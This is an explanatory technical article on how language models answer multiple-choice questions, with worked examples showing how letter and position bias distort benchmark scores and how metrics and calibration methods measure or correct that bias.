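# Option bias in multiple-choice prompts to language models: probability calibration and internal intervention

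## How a language model answers a multiple-choice question

A large language model is a program that estimates what comes next in a text. Researchers often test these models with multiple-choice questions because the answers are easy to mark and to compare across models. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a widely used test, covers 57 subjects with four options per question. Selection bias, a model's tendency to favour certain option letters or positions regardless of the text there, is known to distort scores on MMLU and similar tests. Because of this bias, a model can change its answer when the tester only reorders the options, relabels them or alters the layout. The bias also affects the growing practice of having one model pick the best of several pieces of work. The proposed remedies act at different points between the prompt and the recorded answer.

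### From text to letter probabilities

A model reads text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. For every token in its vocabulary it computes a raw score, the logit, for how well that token would come next. A function named the softmax turns these scores into probabilities. To produce a longer reply, the software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. An option letter is a single token, which makes the usual prompt convenient:

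```
Question: Which planet has the most known moons?
A. Jupiter
B. Saturn
C. Uranus
D. Neptune
Answer:
```

The text breaks off where a letter ought to follow. Suppose a model gives the four letters logits of 2.0, 2.4, 0.5 and 0.0 (invented numbers). The softmax raises the constant e, about 2.718, to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

p(A) = exp(2.0) / [exp(2.0) + exp(2.4) + exp(0.5) + exp(0.0)]

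The four exponentials are 7.39, 11.02, 1.65 and 1.00. Dividing each by their sum, 21.06, gives probabilities of 0.35 for A, 0.52 for B, 0.08 for C and 0.05 for D. The first-token readout takes the most probable letter as the answer, which here is B, the correct option. In a real model, the softmax covers tens of thousands of tokens. Evaluators usually keep only the option letters and rescale their probabilities to sum to one, which leaves the ratios between letters unchanged.

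### What a preference for one letter does

If the same model adds 0.7 to the logit of A on every question, whichever option is labeled A, then A's exponential grows by a factor of exp(0.7), or about 2, and the other exponentials stay the same. The odds of A therefore roughly double on every question, both against each other letter and against the other three combined, but the answer changes only on some questions. The table applies the shift to the question about moons and to an easier one about which planet is nearest the Sun. The options for the easier question are Venus, Mercury, Earth and Mars, with logits of 1.0, 4.0, 0.5 and 0.0.

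| Question | Added to A's logit | A | B | C | D | Likeliest letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most moons | 0 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.08 | 0.05 | B |
| Most moons | 0.7 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.06 | 0.04 | A |
| Nearest the Sun | 0 | 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.03 | 0.02 | B |
| Nearest the Sun | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.87 | 0.03 | 0.02 | B |

On the moons question, B led A by 0.4 logits, less than the 0.7 that A gained, so the model's answer changes to Jupiter. On the Sun question, Mercury led by 3.0 logits, so it remains the answer. The model's answer can therefore depend on the order of the options. If the tester swaps Jupiter and Saturn, Saturn gets the extra 0.7 and the model answers correctly again.

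Real models behave much as this arithmetic suggests. In *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, Ok, Park and Lee (2026) ran 41 openly downloadable models on 12 benchmarks, asking each question once for every rotation of its options. They compared the questions on which the chosen content changed with those on which it stayed the same. A small gap between the two leading letters identified the changing questions with a median AUC of 0.85. (AUC is the chance that a random changing question has a smaller gap than a random stable one; guessing would give 0.5.) The AUC was still 0.76 on questions that a model got wrong in every order, so accuracy does not fully explain the link. They leave open whether the model's internal uncertainty causes the changes.

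The margin between a wrong answer and the right one can be small. In one of their examples, Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, was asked whether a radiator gives off heat, light, solar or electrical energy. It answered A in all four rotations of the options, so it was right only when heat was option A. In the other three orders, it gave heat probabilities of 0.44, 0.44 and 0.32, and option A 0.56, 0.56 and 0.68. Lowering A's logit by 0.25 would have corrected the answer in the first two of these orders, and the third would have needed a reduction of slightly more than 0.75.

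Representing a preference as a constant added to a logit is a simplification. Ok and colleagues added known preferences to models' stored logits to see how various corrections would handle them, but they caution that this does not show models form their own preferences by addition.

### Three ways to read the answer

The first-token readout needs only one run of the model per question, but it requires access to the output probabilities. The model must also connect the option it rates most plausible with that option's letter. Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022) named this ability symbol binding in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* and found that it varied greatly between models. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, gave A the highest probability when the options were pizza, lollipop and French beans, in that order, and again when the order was reversed.

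A model can produce the right answer in words and still fail at symbol binding. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, tested this with a task that needs no outside knowledge, such as choosing the colour of corn from four lettered options when the prompt already says that corn is yellow. Every model they tested could write the word "yellow" when no letters were involved. With letters, the open model Olmo 7B went from near chance to nearly 100% accuracy between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps. Some saved versions that had mastered this task still did poorly on harder tests.

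In cloze scoring, the evaluator places each option's text after the question, without letters, and takes the text with the highest probability as the answer. This doesn't require symbol binding, only good estimates of which continuation is likely. It takes one run per option and a rule for comparing texts of unequal length, because each additional token multiplies the total by a probability below one, which puts long options at a disadvantage. One common rule takes the k-th root of the probability of a k-token text. Another divides by the probability of the same text without the question, which doubles the number of runs. The choice of rule can greatly affect accuracy. For GPT-3 on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, Robinson and colleagues measured 35.0% accuracy with raw probabilities, 46.8% with the root and 57.4% with the division, compared with 41.4% for the lettered prompt. For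 Codex, a version of GPT-3 further trained on computer code and much better at symbol binding, the lettered prompt reached 83.0% and the best cloze rule 65.6%.

The most likely text is also not always the right answer. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, pointed out that different wordings of the same idea, such as "computer" and "PC", split the probability between them. A correct option can then lose because an unlisted synonym takes some of its probability. Other questions cannot be answered without the list of options. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for evaluating language models, notes that cloze scoring cannot properly handle "none of the above", and questions beginning "which of the following" have the same problem.

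Cloze scoring lowers accuracy on some tasks and raises it on others. In *Models Know Models Best*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) found that 22 models averaged 63.6% accuracy on MMLU with letters and 40.1% with cloze scoring. On HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most plausible continuation of a short scene, the models averaged 34.4% with letters and 70.8% with cloze scoring. Removing the letters eliminates letter preferences, but on many exam-style questions it lowers accuracy far more than eliminating those preferences could raise it.

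The remaining method is to let the model write a reply and then extract the choice from it. This works only if the model follows the instruction and names an option. It is often the only method available for commercial models that return text without probabilities. It can also give a different answer from the first-token readout, because a reply may open with "Sure" or with a refusal. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) found in *My Answer is C* that the two methods disagreed on 51.4% of MMLU questions for the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023, and on 13.2% for the 70-billion-parameter version. For the smaller model, the written answers were right 41.0% of the time and the first-token answers 34.9%.

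Extraction can also introduce errors. Wang and colleagues found that simple string matching recovered the intended choice in 55% of replies to opinion-survey questions, while a classifier they trained recovered it in 99%. More recent methods often combine rules with a second model. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) tries a series of text patterns, then asks GPT-4o mini for the letter, and uses the pattern's result only if GPT-4o mini fails. Long replies make the problem worse. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) gives a case in which different rules extract different answers from the same written reasoning. An answer can therefore appear to change because of the extraction rule, even when the model's choice has not changed.

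### Letter and place

A model choosing from a lettered list can have two distinct biases. Letter bias is a preference for a particular letter. For example, the model gives extra probability to "B" wherever B stands in the list and whatever follows it. Position bias is a preference for a particular place in the list, such as the second option, whatever its label. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) drew this distinction in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, where they called letter bias "token bias".

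In the standard prompt, B always labels the second option, so an excess of B answers could reflect a preference for either the letter or the position. *PageRecall* (2026), which covers question answering over research literature, describes the same problem with a system that chose D too often, since D was also the last option shown. Rotating the options does not separate the two explanations, because it moves the contents but leaves the letters running from A to D down the page. An experimenter must instead change the order of the letters, for instance by labelling the list B, D, A, C, or remove them.

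The distinction matters less for correcting a model's output. Zheng and colleagues treat both preferences as a single prior, the probability that a model would give each letter regardless of what the options say. They model the observed probability of a letter as proportional to its prior multiplied by the probability the model assigns to the content beside that letter being correct.

### Two meanings of calibration

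If the prior is known, dividing by it removes the bias. The extra 0.7 logits in the moons example correspond to a prior of 0.40 for A and 0.20 for each other letter. Dividing the shifted probabilities, 0.52 for A and 0.39 for B, by these values gives about 1.3 and 1.9, so B leads again. Rescaling all four results to sum to one returns the original 0.35 and 0.52. In practice, the prior is hard to estimate because the model outputs only the product.

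Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, called this kind of correction calibration, by analogy with zeroing a scale before weighing something. In most of machine learning, calibration instead means that a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard example that, of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct.

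A method can match a model's confidence to its accuracy without removing its preference for certain option letters, and vice versa. Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues found surprisingly effective for matching confidence to accuracy, divides all the logits by the same positive number. This can lower an overconfident 0.9 to 0.7, but it never changes which logit is largest, so a model that chose A because it prefers that letter will still choose A. Dividing the option probabilities by a prior can change which option wins, but it doesn't guarantee that answers with a probability of 0.8 will be right 80% of the time. Papers on option bias generally use "calibration" to mean removing a prior, which Ok and colleagues call by the less ambiguous name "prior correction".

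### Where the logits come from

Some remedies intervene inside the network rather than adjusting its output. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which turn each token of the prompt into a vector (a list of numbers) and pass it through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads working in parallel and one feed-forward block, which many papers call an MLP. An attention head moves information from other positions in the text to the current one. For example, it might carry information about "Saturn" to the final position, where the model has to produce a letter. The feed-forward block processes each position separately.

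Heads and blocks add their results to the existing vector. This running sum is the residual stream, and *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes it as the only channel through which the components communicate across layers and positions. After the last layer, the output matrix (or unembedding matrix) converts the vector at the final position into logits. The matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and the logit of "A" measures how strongly the final vector points along the row for "A".

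Because the final vector is a sum, each logit is also a sum, apart from the effect of a normalisation step just before the output matrix. If a head or block pushed the vector by the same amount along the matrix's row for "A" on every question, it would produce the constant shift in the worked example. Researchers can look for such components because only a few components have much effect on the letters' scores. Wiegreffe and colleagues studied Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers of 32 heads, and traced the choice of letter mainly to attention in layer 24. They also found that only one to four heads in a layer contributed noticeably to the score of any option letter.

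## How far surface changes move the answers, and how this is measured

Surface features such as the letters and order of the options, punctuation, wording and the examples before the question can change a model's answer even when the meaning stays the same. To measure option bias, a tester has to keep the punctuation, wording and examples fixed while moving the options.

### Formatting, wording and worked examples

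Testers often place a few solved questions at the top of a prompt to show the model the task and the expected answer format. Researchers call this few-shot prompting, and they call prompting without examples zero-shot. In 2021, Zhao and colleagues gave the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 four film-review sentences marked positive or negative and asked it to classify new ones. Changing only the order of the four examples could move accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%. Adding examples did not reliably help. On a task with 14 topics, mean accuracy fell from 36.0% with no examples to 25.9% with one.

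They traced the instability to three biases in GPT-3, which favoured answers that were frequent among the examples, answers near the end of the prompt, and words common in its training text. In the topic task it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist", although the test contained equal numbers of both. The combined effect was usually a simple shift in the output probabilities. For one film-review prompt, raising the probability required to answer "Positive" from 0.5 to 0.68 would have brought accuracy to 94%. This is equivalent to subtracting about 0.75 from the logit of "Positive", much like the shift applied to A in the moons example.

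Formatting alone can have effects of similar size. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) used a small grammar to generate equivalent layouts of the same prompt, varying the capitals, the spacing, the mark after "Passage" or "Answer", and the numbering of the options. Across 53 tasks with ten random layouts each, the median gap between the best and worst layout was 7.5 percentage points. The largest gap was 76 points, for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA 2. No layout was good for every model, so the choice of layout could change which model scored higher. When the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA 2 differed by at least two points under one layout, there was a 14% chance that another layout would reverse their order by at least two points.

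*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews an evaluation of 20 models on 39 tasks in which paraphrasing the instructions changed both the models' scores and their ranking. It also cites a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2.

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals*, varied only the character that separates one worked example from the next, trying 30 punctuation marks and symbols. The gap between the best and worst character on MMLU was 18.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5 7B and 29.4 for Gemma 2 9B, enough to put any of the tested models first. Llama 3.1 70B was no steadier than the 8B version. GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with "?", but its mean over the 30 characters was 69.3% with a standard deviation of 8.8. The question mark was therefore about four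 standard deviations below the mean, and a best-to-worst gap of this kind is a poor guide to the effect of a typical choice.

Some of the reported instability comes from how the answers are marked. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the same questions in 12 prompt templates and marked the answers in two ways. The conventional method for multiple-choice tests compares the probabilities of the options. In the other method, the model writes a reply and a second model judges whether it matches the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy under conventional marking ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across the templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. The average correlation between different templates' rankings of the models rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means identical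 rankings. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) reports a similar result for 140,000 replies from four models, where much of the difference in accuracy between formats depended on whether a program could extract an answer from the reply.

Accuracy can stay steady across templates even when individual answers change. Hua and colleagues also had people mark Gemma 2's replies to 50 questions from each multiple-choice test under all 12 templates. The model was either right under every template or wrong under every template on 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions, but on only 52% of those from GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-level science questions. Accuracy still barely changed, because about as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

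Recent large models are steadier on some tests but not on others. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), the accuracy of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 on 1,037 law-school admission questions stayed within two points across prompt styles, though accuracy of 97–99% left little room for movement. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that typos and changed spacing still lowered large models' scores by several points, with the largest losses for GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored between 36% and 67% on five legal classification tasks with the benchmark's standard few-shot prompt, while two Claude models scored above 87% on all five. A simpler prompt without examples restored GPT-5.4's accuracy where the researchers tried it.

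### Moving the correct answer

Reordering the options is a cleaner test than rewording because the wording stays the same. In a simple version from 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested models on MMLU as published, then four more times with every correct answer moved to A, then to B, C and D. A model that chose by content alone would score the same each time. The table gives accuracy in percent, and its last column gives the placement range, which is the gap between the best and worst placements.

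| Model | As published | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D | Placement range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| llama-30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 | 27.0 |
| vicuna-v1.3-33B | 57.0 | 59.5 | 58.6 | 65.8 | 44.8 | 21.0 |
| falcon-40B | 51.8 | 46.3 | 45.2 | 64.8 | 47.9 | 19.6 |
| falcon-inst-40B | 51.5 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 55.7 | 69.1 | 30.8 |
| llama-2-70B | 64.0 | 61.5 | 68.6 | 64.1 | 62.0 | 7.1 |
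| gpt-3.5-turbo | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 | 13.3 |

On the published test, gpt-3.5-turbo led llama-30B by 14 points, but llama-30B led by three points when every correct answer was at A. The favoured letter also differed between models, and Zheng and colleagues found no consistent pattern even among models of one family trained on the same data. All six models are old. Among the newer models in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026), the largest, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.2, were much more stable, while the small Qwen3-1.7B still fluctuated widely.

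The published score of each model in the table is within about one point of the average of its four placements. When the correct answers are spread fairly evenly across the letters, a model's losses on other questions offset its gains on those whose correct answer has its favoured letter. A good overall score therefore does not show that a model lacks option bias. Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models*, found the same pattern on a test made from Chilean teacher examinations. Some models scored lower when the correct answer was D, yet their ordinary scores were very close to the four-placement average.

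The test can also show whether a model recognises correct options without reading the question. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) showed three models only the options from 400 legal items, with the correct option in each of the four places in turn. A model that ignored the text of the options would be correct in each place as often as it picks that place, so its four accuracies would add up to 1. GPT-5.6 picked the places almost equally often but scored about 0.50 in each, for a total near 2. Its accuracy came partly from clues in the wording of the options, which reordering does not remove.

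### Leaderboards and surveys

Developers use leaderboards, which rank models by benchmark score, to choose between models. In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) tested how much small changes to MMLU alter the ranking of 11 models. Replacing the answer letters with rare symbols, fixing the position of the correct answer or switching to cloze scoring moved some models by up to eight places.

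The test of a plain shuffle used three subjects, checked by hand because an option such as "all of the above" stops making sense when it moves. Five of the 11 models changed rank. Yi-6b fell from third to ninth and Llama2-13b-chat rose from ninth to fifth, while the top two kept their places. The three subjects contain only about 300 questions, so chance accounts for some of the movement among models with similar scores. In a broader comparison, Ok and colleagues found that about 15% of model pairs changed order when the options were rotated on a typical benchmark with four or more options.

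Option bias does more damage in surveys, because the questions have no correct answer. Researchers ask models opinion and census questions and compare the probabilities of the options with the answers of real populations. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) did this with 43 models and 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. They defined A-bias as the average probability a model gives to the letter A over all orders of the options, minus 1/k, the probability an unbiased model would give it on a question with k options. Every model had a substantial A-bias, and it was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer. On the question about sex, the order of "male" and "female" determined which one GPT-2 seemed to over-represent.

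Averaging each option's probability over all orders of the options removes the preference for particular letters and positions. After this averaging, models without chat training split their answers almost evenly on every question, whether or not the American population was divided on it. A model that splits its answers evenly will seem closest to whichever demographic group is most evenly divided. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that this explained, without appeal to the models' training data, the differences between groups that had led earlier studies to conclude that models represent some groups better than others.

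*Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) compared the effects of response order and typing errors in the question. For Llama 2 7B, changing the order shifted the answers by 24.9 on average, while the three kinds of typing error shifted them by at most 2.3 on the same scale. The corresponding figures for the 13B version were 45.8 and 11.7.

### Letter counts and RStd

The most obvious way to measure option bias is to count how often a model chooses each letter. Zheng and colleagues drew samples of 1,000 MMLU questions in which each letter was the correct answer 250 times. On these samples, llama-30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8% of the time.

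Counting how often a model chooses each letter can mislead on an ordinary test, where the correct answers may be unevenly distributed among the letters. Suppose that 40% of the correct answers are A and 20% each are B, C and D. A model that answers everything correctly will choose A twice as often as any other letter, even though it has no preference for A. A model that tends to avoid A could choose all four letters equally often on the same test.

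Zheng and colleagues therefore proposed RStd, the standard deviation of recalls. The recall of a letter is the model's accuracy on the questions whose correct answer has that letter. With recalls R(A) to R(D) and their mean M,

RStd = √{ [ (R(A) − M)² + (R(B) − M)² + (R(C) − M)² + (R(D) − M)² ] / 4 }

A perfect model has 100% recall for every letter and an RStd of zero, however unevenly the correct answers are distributed among the letters. Applying the formula to the four placements in the table above gives 9.7 points for llama-30B and 4.8 for gpt-3.5-turbo. On the published MMLU, where each question appears once, Zheng and colleagues measured 5.5 for gpt-3.5-turbo.

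The published version assumes that questions are equally hard whichever letter is correct. If the questions with answer D are harder than those with answer A, the recalls will differ even without any bias. Asking every question once for each placement of its correct answer removes this problem, because all four recalls then come from the same questions. Ok and colleagues call the measure computed this way balanced RStd. It summarises the same four accuracies as the placement range, which depends only on the highest and lowest of them.

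### Counting the answers that change

RStd requires an answer key and does not directly measure individual questions. The flip rate, which needs no key, is the share of questions on which the model chooses different content as the options are rotated through their cyclic orderings. The radiator question counts as a flip because Phi-3-mini always answered A, which stood for a different kind of energy each time.

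Four rotations are a small part of the 24 possible orders of four options, so they miss some unstable questions. When Ok and colleagues ran eight models under all 24 orders, the average flip rate was 47%, against 38% for the rotations alone. The ranking of the results hardly changed, so the rotations are good enough for comparing models. *Maya a1* (2026) tested a model built to pick one option from a list. Two random orders exposed only 56% of the unstable questions with five options and 48% of those with twelve, while four orders exposed 92% and 82%. The model's accuracy was 41.6% on the unstable questions and 78.6% on the rest.

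The flip rate is tied to accuracy by simple arithmetic. A question that flips gets at least one wrong answer among its n orderings, since only one content is correct. The share of flipping questions can therefore be at most n times the share of wrong answers:

flip rate ≤ n × (1 − accuracy)

A model with 95% accuracy on four-option questions can flip on at most 20% of them, so a low flip rate is partly, but not entirely, a by-product of high accuracy. On four-option tests where accuracy was 75% or lower, the formula sets no limit, but Ok and colleagues still found a correlation of −0.88 between the flip rate and accuracy.

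A model can also have a low flip rate because it repeats the same mistake. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (2026) therefore uses worst-case accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly in every option order, and divides it by average accuracy to get the share of accuracy that survives reordering. This ratio fell as the number of options grew. Testers cannot try every order of a long list, so measured worst-case accuracy is usually somewhat too high.

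All these counts assume that the same prompt always gets the same answer. That holds when the tester takes the most probable letter as the answer, but commercial models can answer differently from one call to the next. Ok and colleagues gave GPT-6 Luna the same prompts twice, and its answer changed on 16.8% of questions. Rotating the options changed it on 21.0%. For the two other commercial models they tested, rotating the options changed about as many answers as repeating the prompt. A flip rate for such a model therefore means little unless it is compared with how often answers change when the same prompt is repeated.

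### Flip rate and skew

The flip rate measures how often answers change, but not how they are distributed across the letters. Ok and colleagues measure that with the skew. They take only the questions that flip, calculate each letter's share of the answers to those questions, and compute the standard deviation of the shares. The skew is zero if the changing answers are spread evenly across the letters.

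These two numbers are connected to the simplest score, the standard deviation of the letter shares over all answers. The connection holds when every option of every question appears under each letter equally often, as in the cyclic orderings.

Take a question with n options on which the model keeps choosing the same content. Over the n rotations that content stands once under each letter, so the answers fall once on each letter, and each letter's share is exactly 1/n. This is true whether the content is right or wrong. Only flipping questions can make the overall shares uneven. Let F be the flip rate, g(r) the share of the flipping questions' answers that fall on letter r, and f(r) the share of all answers on r. Since the stable questions make up 1 − F of the test,

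f(r) = (1 − F) × 1/n + F × g(r)

Subtracting 1/n from both sides gives

f(r) − 1/n = F × [g(r) − 1/n]

For every letter, the overall share differs from 1/n by F times as much as the flipping questions' share does. A standard deviation is computed from exactly these differences, so it shrinks by the same factor:

SD of all letter shares = flip rate × skew

Two invented models answering four-option questions show why the product can mislead. Model X flips on 20% of questions, and more than half of its changing answers are A. Model Y flips twice as often but favours A only mildly.

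| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Flipping questions' answers on A / B / C / D | 0.55 / 0.15 / 0.15 / 0.15 | 0.40 / 0.20 / 0.20 / 0.20 |
| Skew | 0.173 | 0.087 |
| All answers on A / B / C / D | 0.31 / 0.23 / 0.23 / 0.23 | 0.31 / 0.23 / 0.23 / 0.23 |
| SD of all letter shares | 0.035 | 0.035 |

For model X, the skew is the square root of (0.30² + 3 × 0.10²)/4, or 0.173, and multiplying by 0.20 gives 0.035. For model Y, it is the square root of (0.15² + 3 × 0.05²)/4, or 0.087, and multiplying by 0.40 gives 0.035 again. The two models have the same score and the same share of answers on every letter, so no statistic computed from those shares can distinguish them. But reordering the options changes model Y's answer on twice as many questions as model X's.

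Ok and colleagues compared base models with their developers' instruction-tuned versions. In 30% of the comparisons, the SD of the letter shares and the flip rate moved in opposite directions, so one improved while the other worsened. The figure was still 16% when they kept only the cases in which both changes were larger than sampling error. They also found that the skew reflects the model's prior, since on four-option tests the changing answers fell mostly on the letters that its estimated prior favours. The flip rate depends more on how close the leading options are.

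Balanced RStd and the placement range split in a similar way. When all correct answers stand at letter j, a model's accuracy is

accuracy at j = S + F × h(j)

where S is the share of questions it gets right in every rotation and h(j) is its accuracy on the flipping questions at that placement. S is the same for every letter, so balanced RStd equals the flip rate times the standard deviation of h, and the placement range equals the flip rate times the range of h. No placement can therefore raise or lower accuracy by more than the flip rate.

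With two options, h and g are the same. With more, a model's answers can be strongly skewed toward some positions without its accuracy depending on where the correct answer is placed. Suppose four options rotate through the positions, and a model alternates between two of them so that its answer is always A or C. If one of those two options is correct, the model is right at two placements and wrong at the other two. If neither is correct, it is wrong at every placement, and moving the correct answer makes no difference. Such cases are uncommon, and across the models and benchmarks that Ok and colleagues tested, the standard deviations of h and g had a rank correlation of 0.92.

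The identity holds only when the orderings are balanced. When Ok and colleagues replaced the rotations with random sets of four orders, the SD of the letter shares typically differed from the product by about a sixth, because stable answers were no longer spread evenly across the letters. A tester can compute that unevenness from the orders used, without an answer key, and subtract it.

Since the measures record different things, an intervention can improve one and worsen another. In *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026), having a Qwen model reason before answering ARC-Challenge questions raised both its accuracy and its RStd but did not clearly change its flip rate.

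### Divergence scores

Some papers compare whole distributions of letters. The choice Kullback–Leibler divergence, or CKLD, compares the share of correct answers on each letter, c(r), with the share of the model's answers on that letter, f(r):

CKLD = sum over the letters of c(r) × log[c(r) / f(r)]

CKLD accounts for an uneven answer key. If 40% of a test's correct answers are A, a perfect model also chooses A 40% of the time, and its CKLD is zero. CKLD also gives extra weight to large differences between the model's choices and the key. With correct answers spread evenly over four letters and natural logarithms, shares of 0.31/0.23/0.23/0.23 give 0.009, while shares twice as far from even, 0.37/0.21/0.21/0.21, give 0.033, nearly four times as much. If a model never chooses a letter that is sometimes correct, its CKLD is infinite.

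Total variation distance is easier to interpret. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, which equals the share of answers that would have to move to another letter to make them match. Models X and Y are both 0.06 from an even split, so 6% of each model's answers would have to move. Like the standard deviation, this distance is exactly the flip rate times the distance for the flipping questions alone (0.20 × 0.30 for X and 0.40 × 0.15 for Y). Ok and colleagues prove only that the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the letter shares from an even split is at most the flip rate times the divergence for the flipping questions.

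Neither score measures whether individual answers are correct. On a test with correct answers spread evenly across A to D, a model that always chose the letter after the correct one, and A when the correct answer was D, would get every question wrong and still have a CKLD and a total variation distance of zero.

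## Correcting the output with a content-free prompt or a batch of questions

A model's preference for a letter, whatever its cause, can affect the first-token answer only through the letters' output probabilities. People who favour correcting the output therefore estimate the prior over the letters and divide the output probabilities by it. This requires no retraining or internal changes, and a test of 10,000 questions needs at most a few extra runs. If the preference is close to a constant shift, as in the moons example, the division also preserves the model's information about the options. The methods differ mainly in the inputs they use to estimate the prior.

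### An empty question

Zhao and colleagues started from a standard formula for adjusting a classifier's output, where p is the list of label probabilities:

q = softmax(Wp + b)

"Calibrate Before Use" adjusts a model's label probabilities using a matrix of weights, W, and a list of constants, b. W has non-zero entries only on its diagonal, so each label gets a single multiplier. Choosing the multipliers normally takes labelled data, but the method infers them from a prompt that keeps the worked examples and puts "N/A" where the new text would go. An unbiased model would rate "Positive" and "Negative" equally likely for this prompt. After two example film reviews, one negative and one positive, GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%.

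They did the same with an empty string and with the placeholder that some models use for a hidden word. Averaging the three results gave p_cf, the content-free probabilities. They then set

W = diag(p_cf)⁻¹ and b = 0

Inverting a diagonal matrix replaces each diagonal entry with its reciprocal, so multiplying p by W divides each label's probability by its content-free probability. The softmax changes the resulting values but not their order. Zhao and colleagues called the method contextual calibration because the estimate depends on the context. A different set of worked examples gives a different p_cf, so the tester has to measure it again for each prompt.

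The table applies the division to a question with four options, using invented numbers.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed probability | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Content-free probability | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Observed ÷ content-free | 0.80 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rescaled to sum to one | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

The correction changes the answer from A to B because adding the question to the prompt lowered the model's probability for A from 0.50 to 0.40 and raised its probability for B from 0.20 to 0.30.

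Zhao and colleagues also tried subtracting the content-free probabilities, setting b to −p_cf and leaving the multipliers at one. Division worked better for classification, and subtraction worked better for tasks where the answer could be any of about 50,000 tokens. In the table, subtraction gives −0.10, 0.10, 0 and 0, so B scores highest with either method. But division is much more sensitive to small content-free probabilities. If the content-free prompt had given A 0.58 and D 0.02, D's ratio would be 0.10/0.02, or 5, by far the highest, while B would still score highest with subtraction.

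With four worked examples, the correction raised the accuracy of the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 at sorting news stories by topic from 61.0% to 85.9%. With no examples, it raised that version's accuracy on the 14-topic task from 22.0% to 59.7%. On the news task without examples, the corrected 2.7-billion-parameter version beat the uncorrected 175-billion-parameter version by 19.3 percentage points. There was little to gain where accuracy was already high. On film reviews with eight examples, the largest version's accuracy fell from 95.6% to 95.3%.

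Accuracy varied with the placeholder used as the empty input. For film reviews with one worked example, it was 66.5% without correction, 69.1% with "the", 74.2% with "N/A" and 79.4% with "the man." Zhao and colleagues concluded that many good choices exist, and on the news task their average of three placeholders performed almost as well as the best diagonal matrix they could find with labelled data. However, the labels in these experiments were words such as "Positive", not option letters.

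### Random words from the task

A content-free prompt cannot reveal a bias that comes from the vocabulary of the task. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (Fei, Hou et al., 2023) gives the example of a model that decides from medical notes whether a patient is sick or healthy. Medical language is more common in texts about sick people, so the words of almost any note push the model toward "sick".

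They found a strong effect of this kind when GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, classified tweets as hateful or neutral. The model favored neither label when given random English words, but it assigned "hate" a probability of 0.95 when given random words from the tweets, even though the two classes were nearly balanced in the data.

In their method, domain-context calibration, the tester pools the words of the unlabelled test texts and randomly draws as many as an average text contains. The resulting string uses the task's vocabulary but makes no sense as a whole. The tester runs the model on 20 such strings, averages the probability of each label, and divides the label probabilities for each test text by these averages, as in contextual calibration.

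Fei and colleagues tested GPT-J on 24 classification datasets and GPT-3 on a subset of them, with eight worked examples in each prompt. They used macro-F1, which measures how well a model finds each class without false alarms, weighting all classes equally. Domain-context calibration, which uses random task words, raised the average score by 20% for GPT-J and 18% for GPT-3. The gains were largest on tasks whose vocabulary biased the model towards one label. On three such tweet tasks, GPT-J scored 50.8 without correction, 48.4 with contextual calibration and 64.2 with domain-context calibration. Without worked examples, contextual calibration lowered GPT-J's score from 56.0 to 30.9, while domain-context calibration raised it to 65.9.

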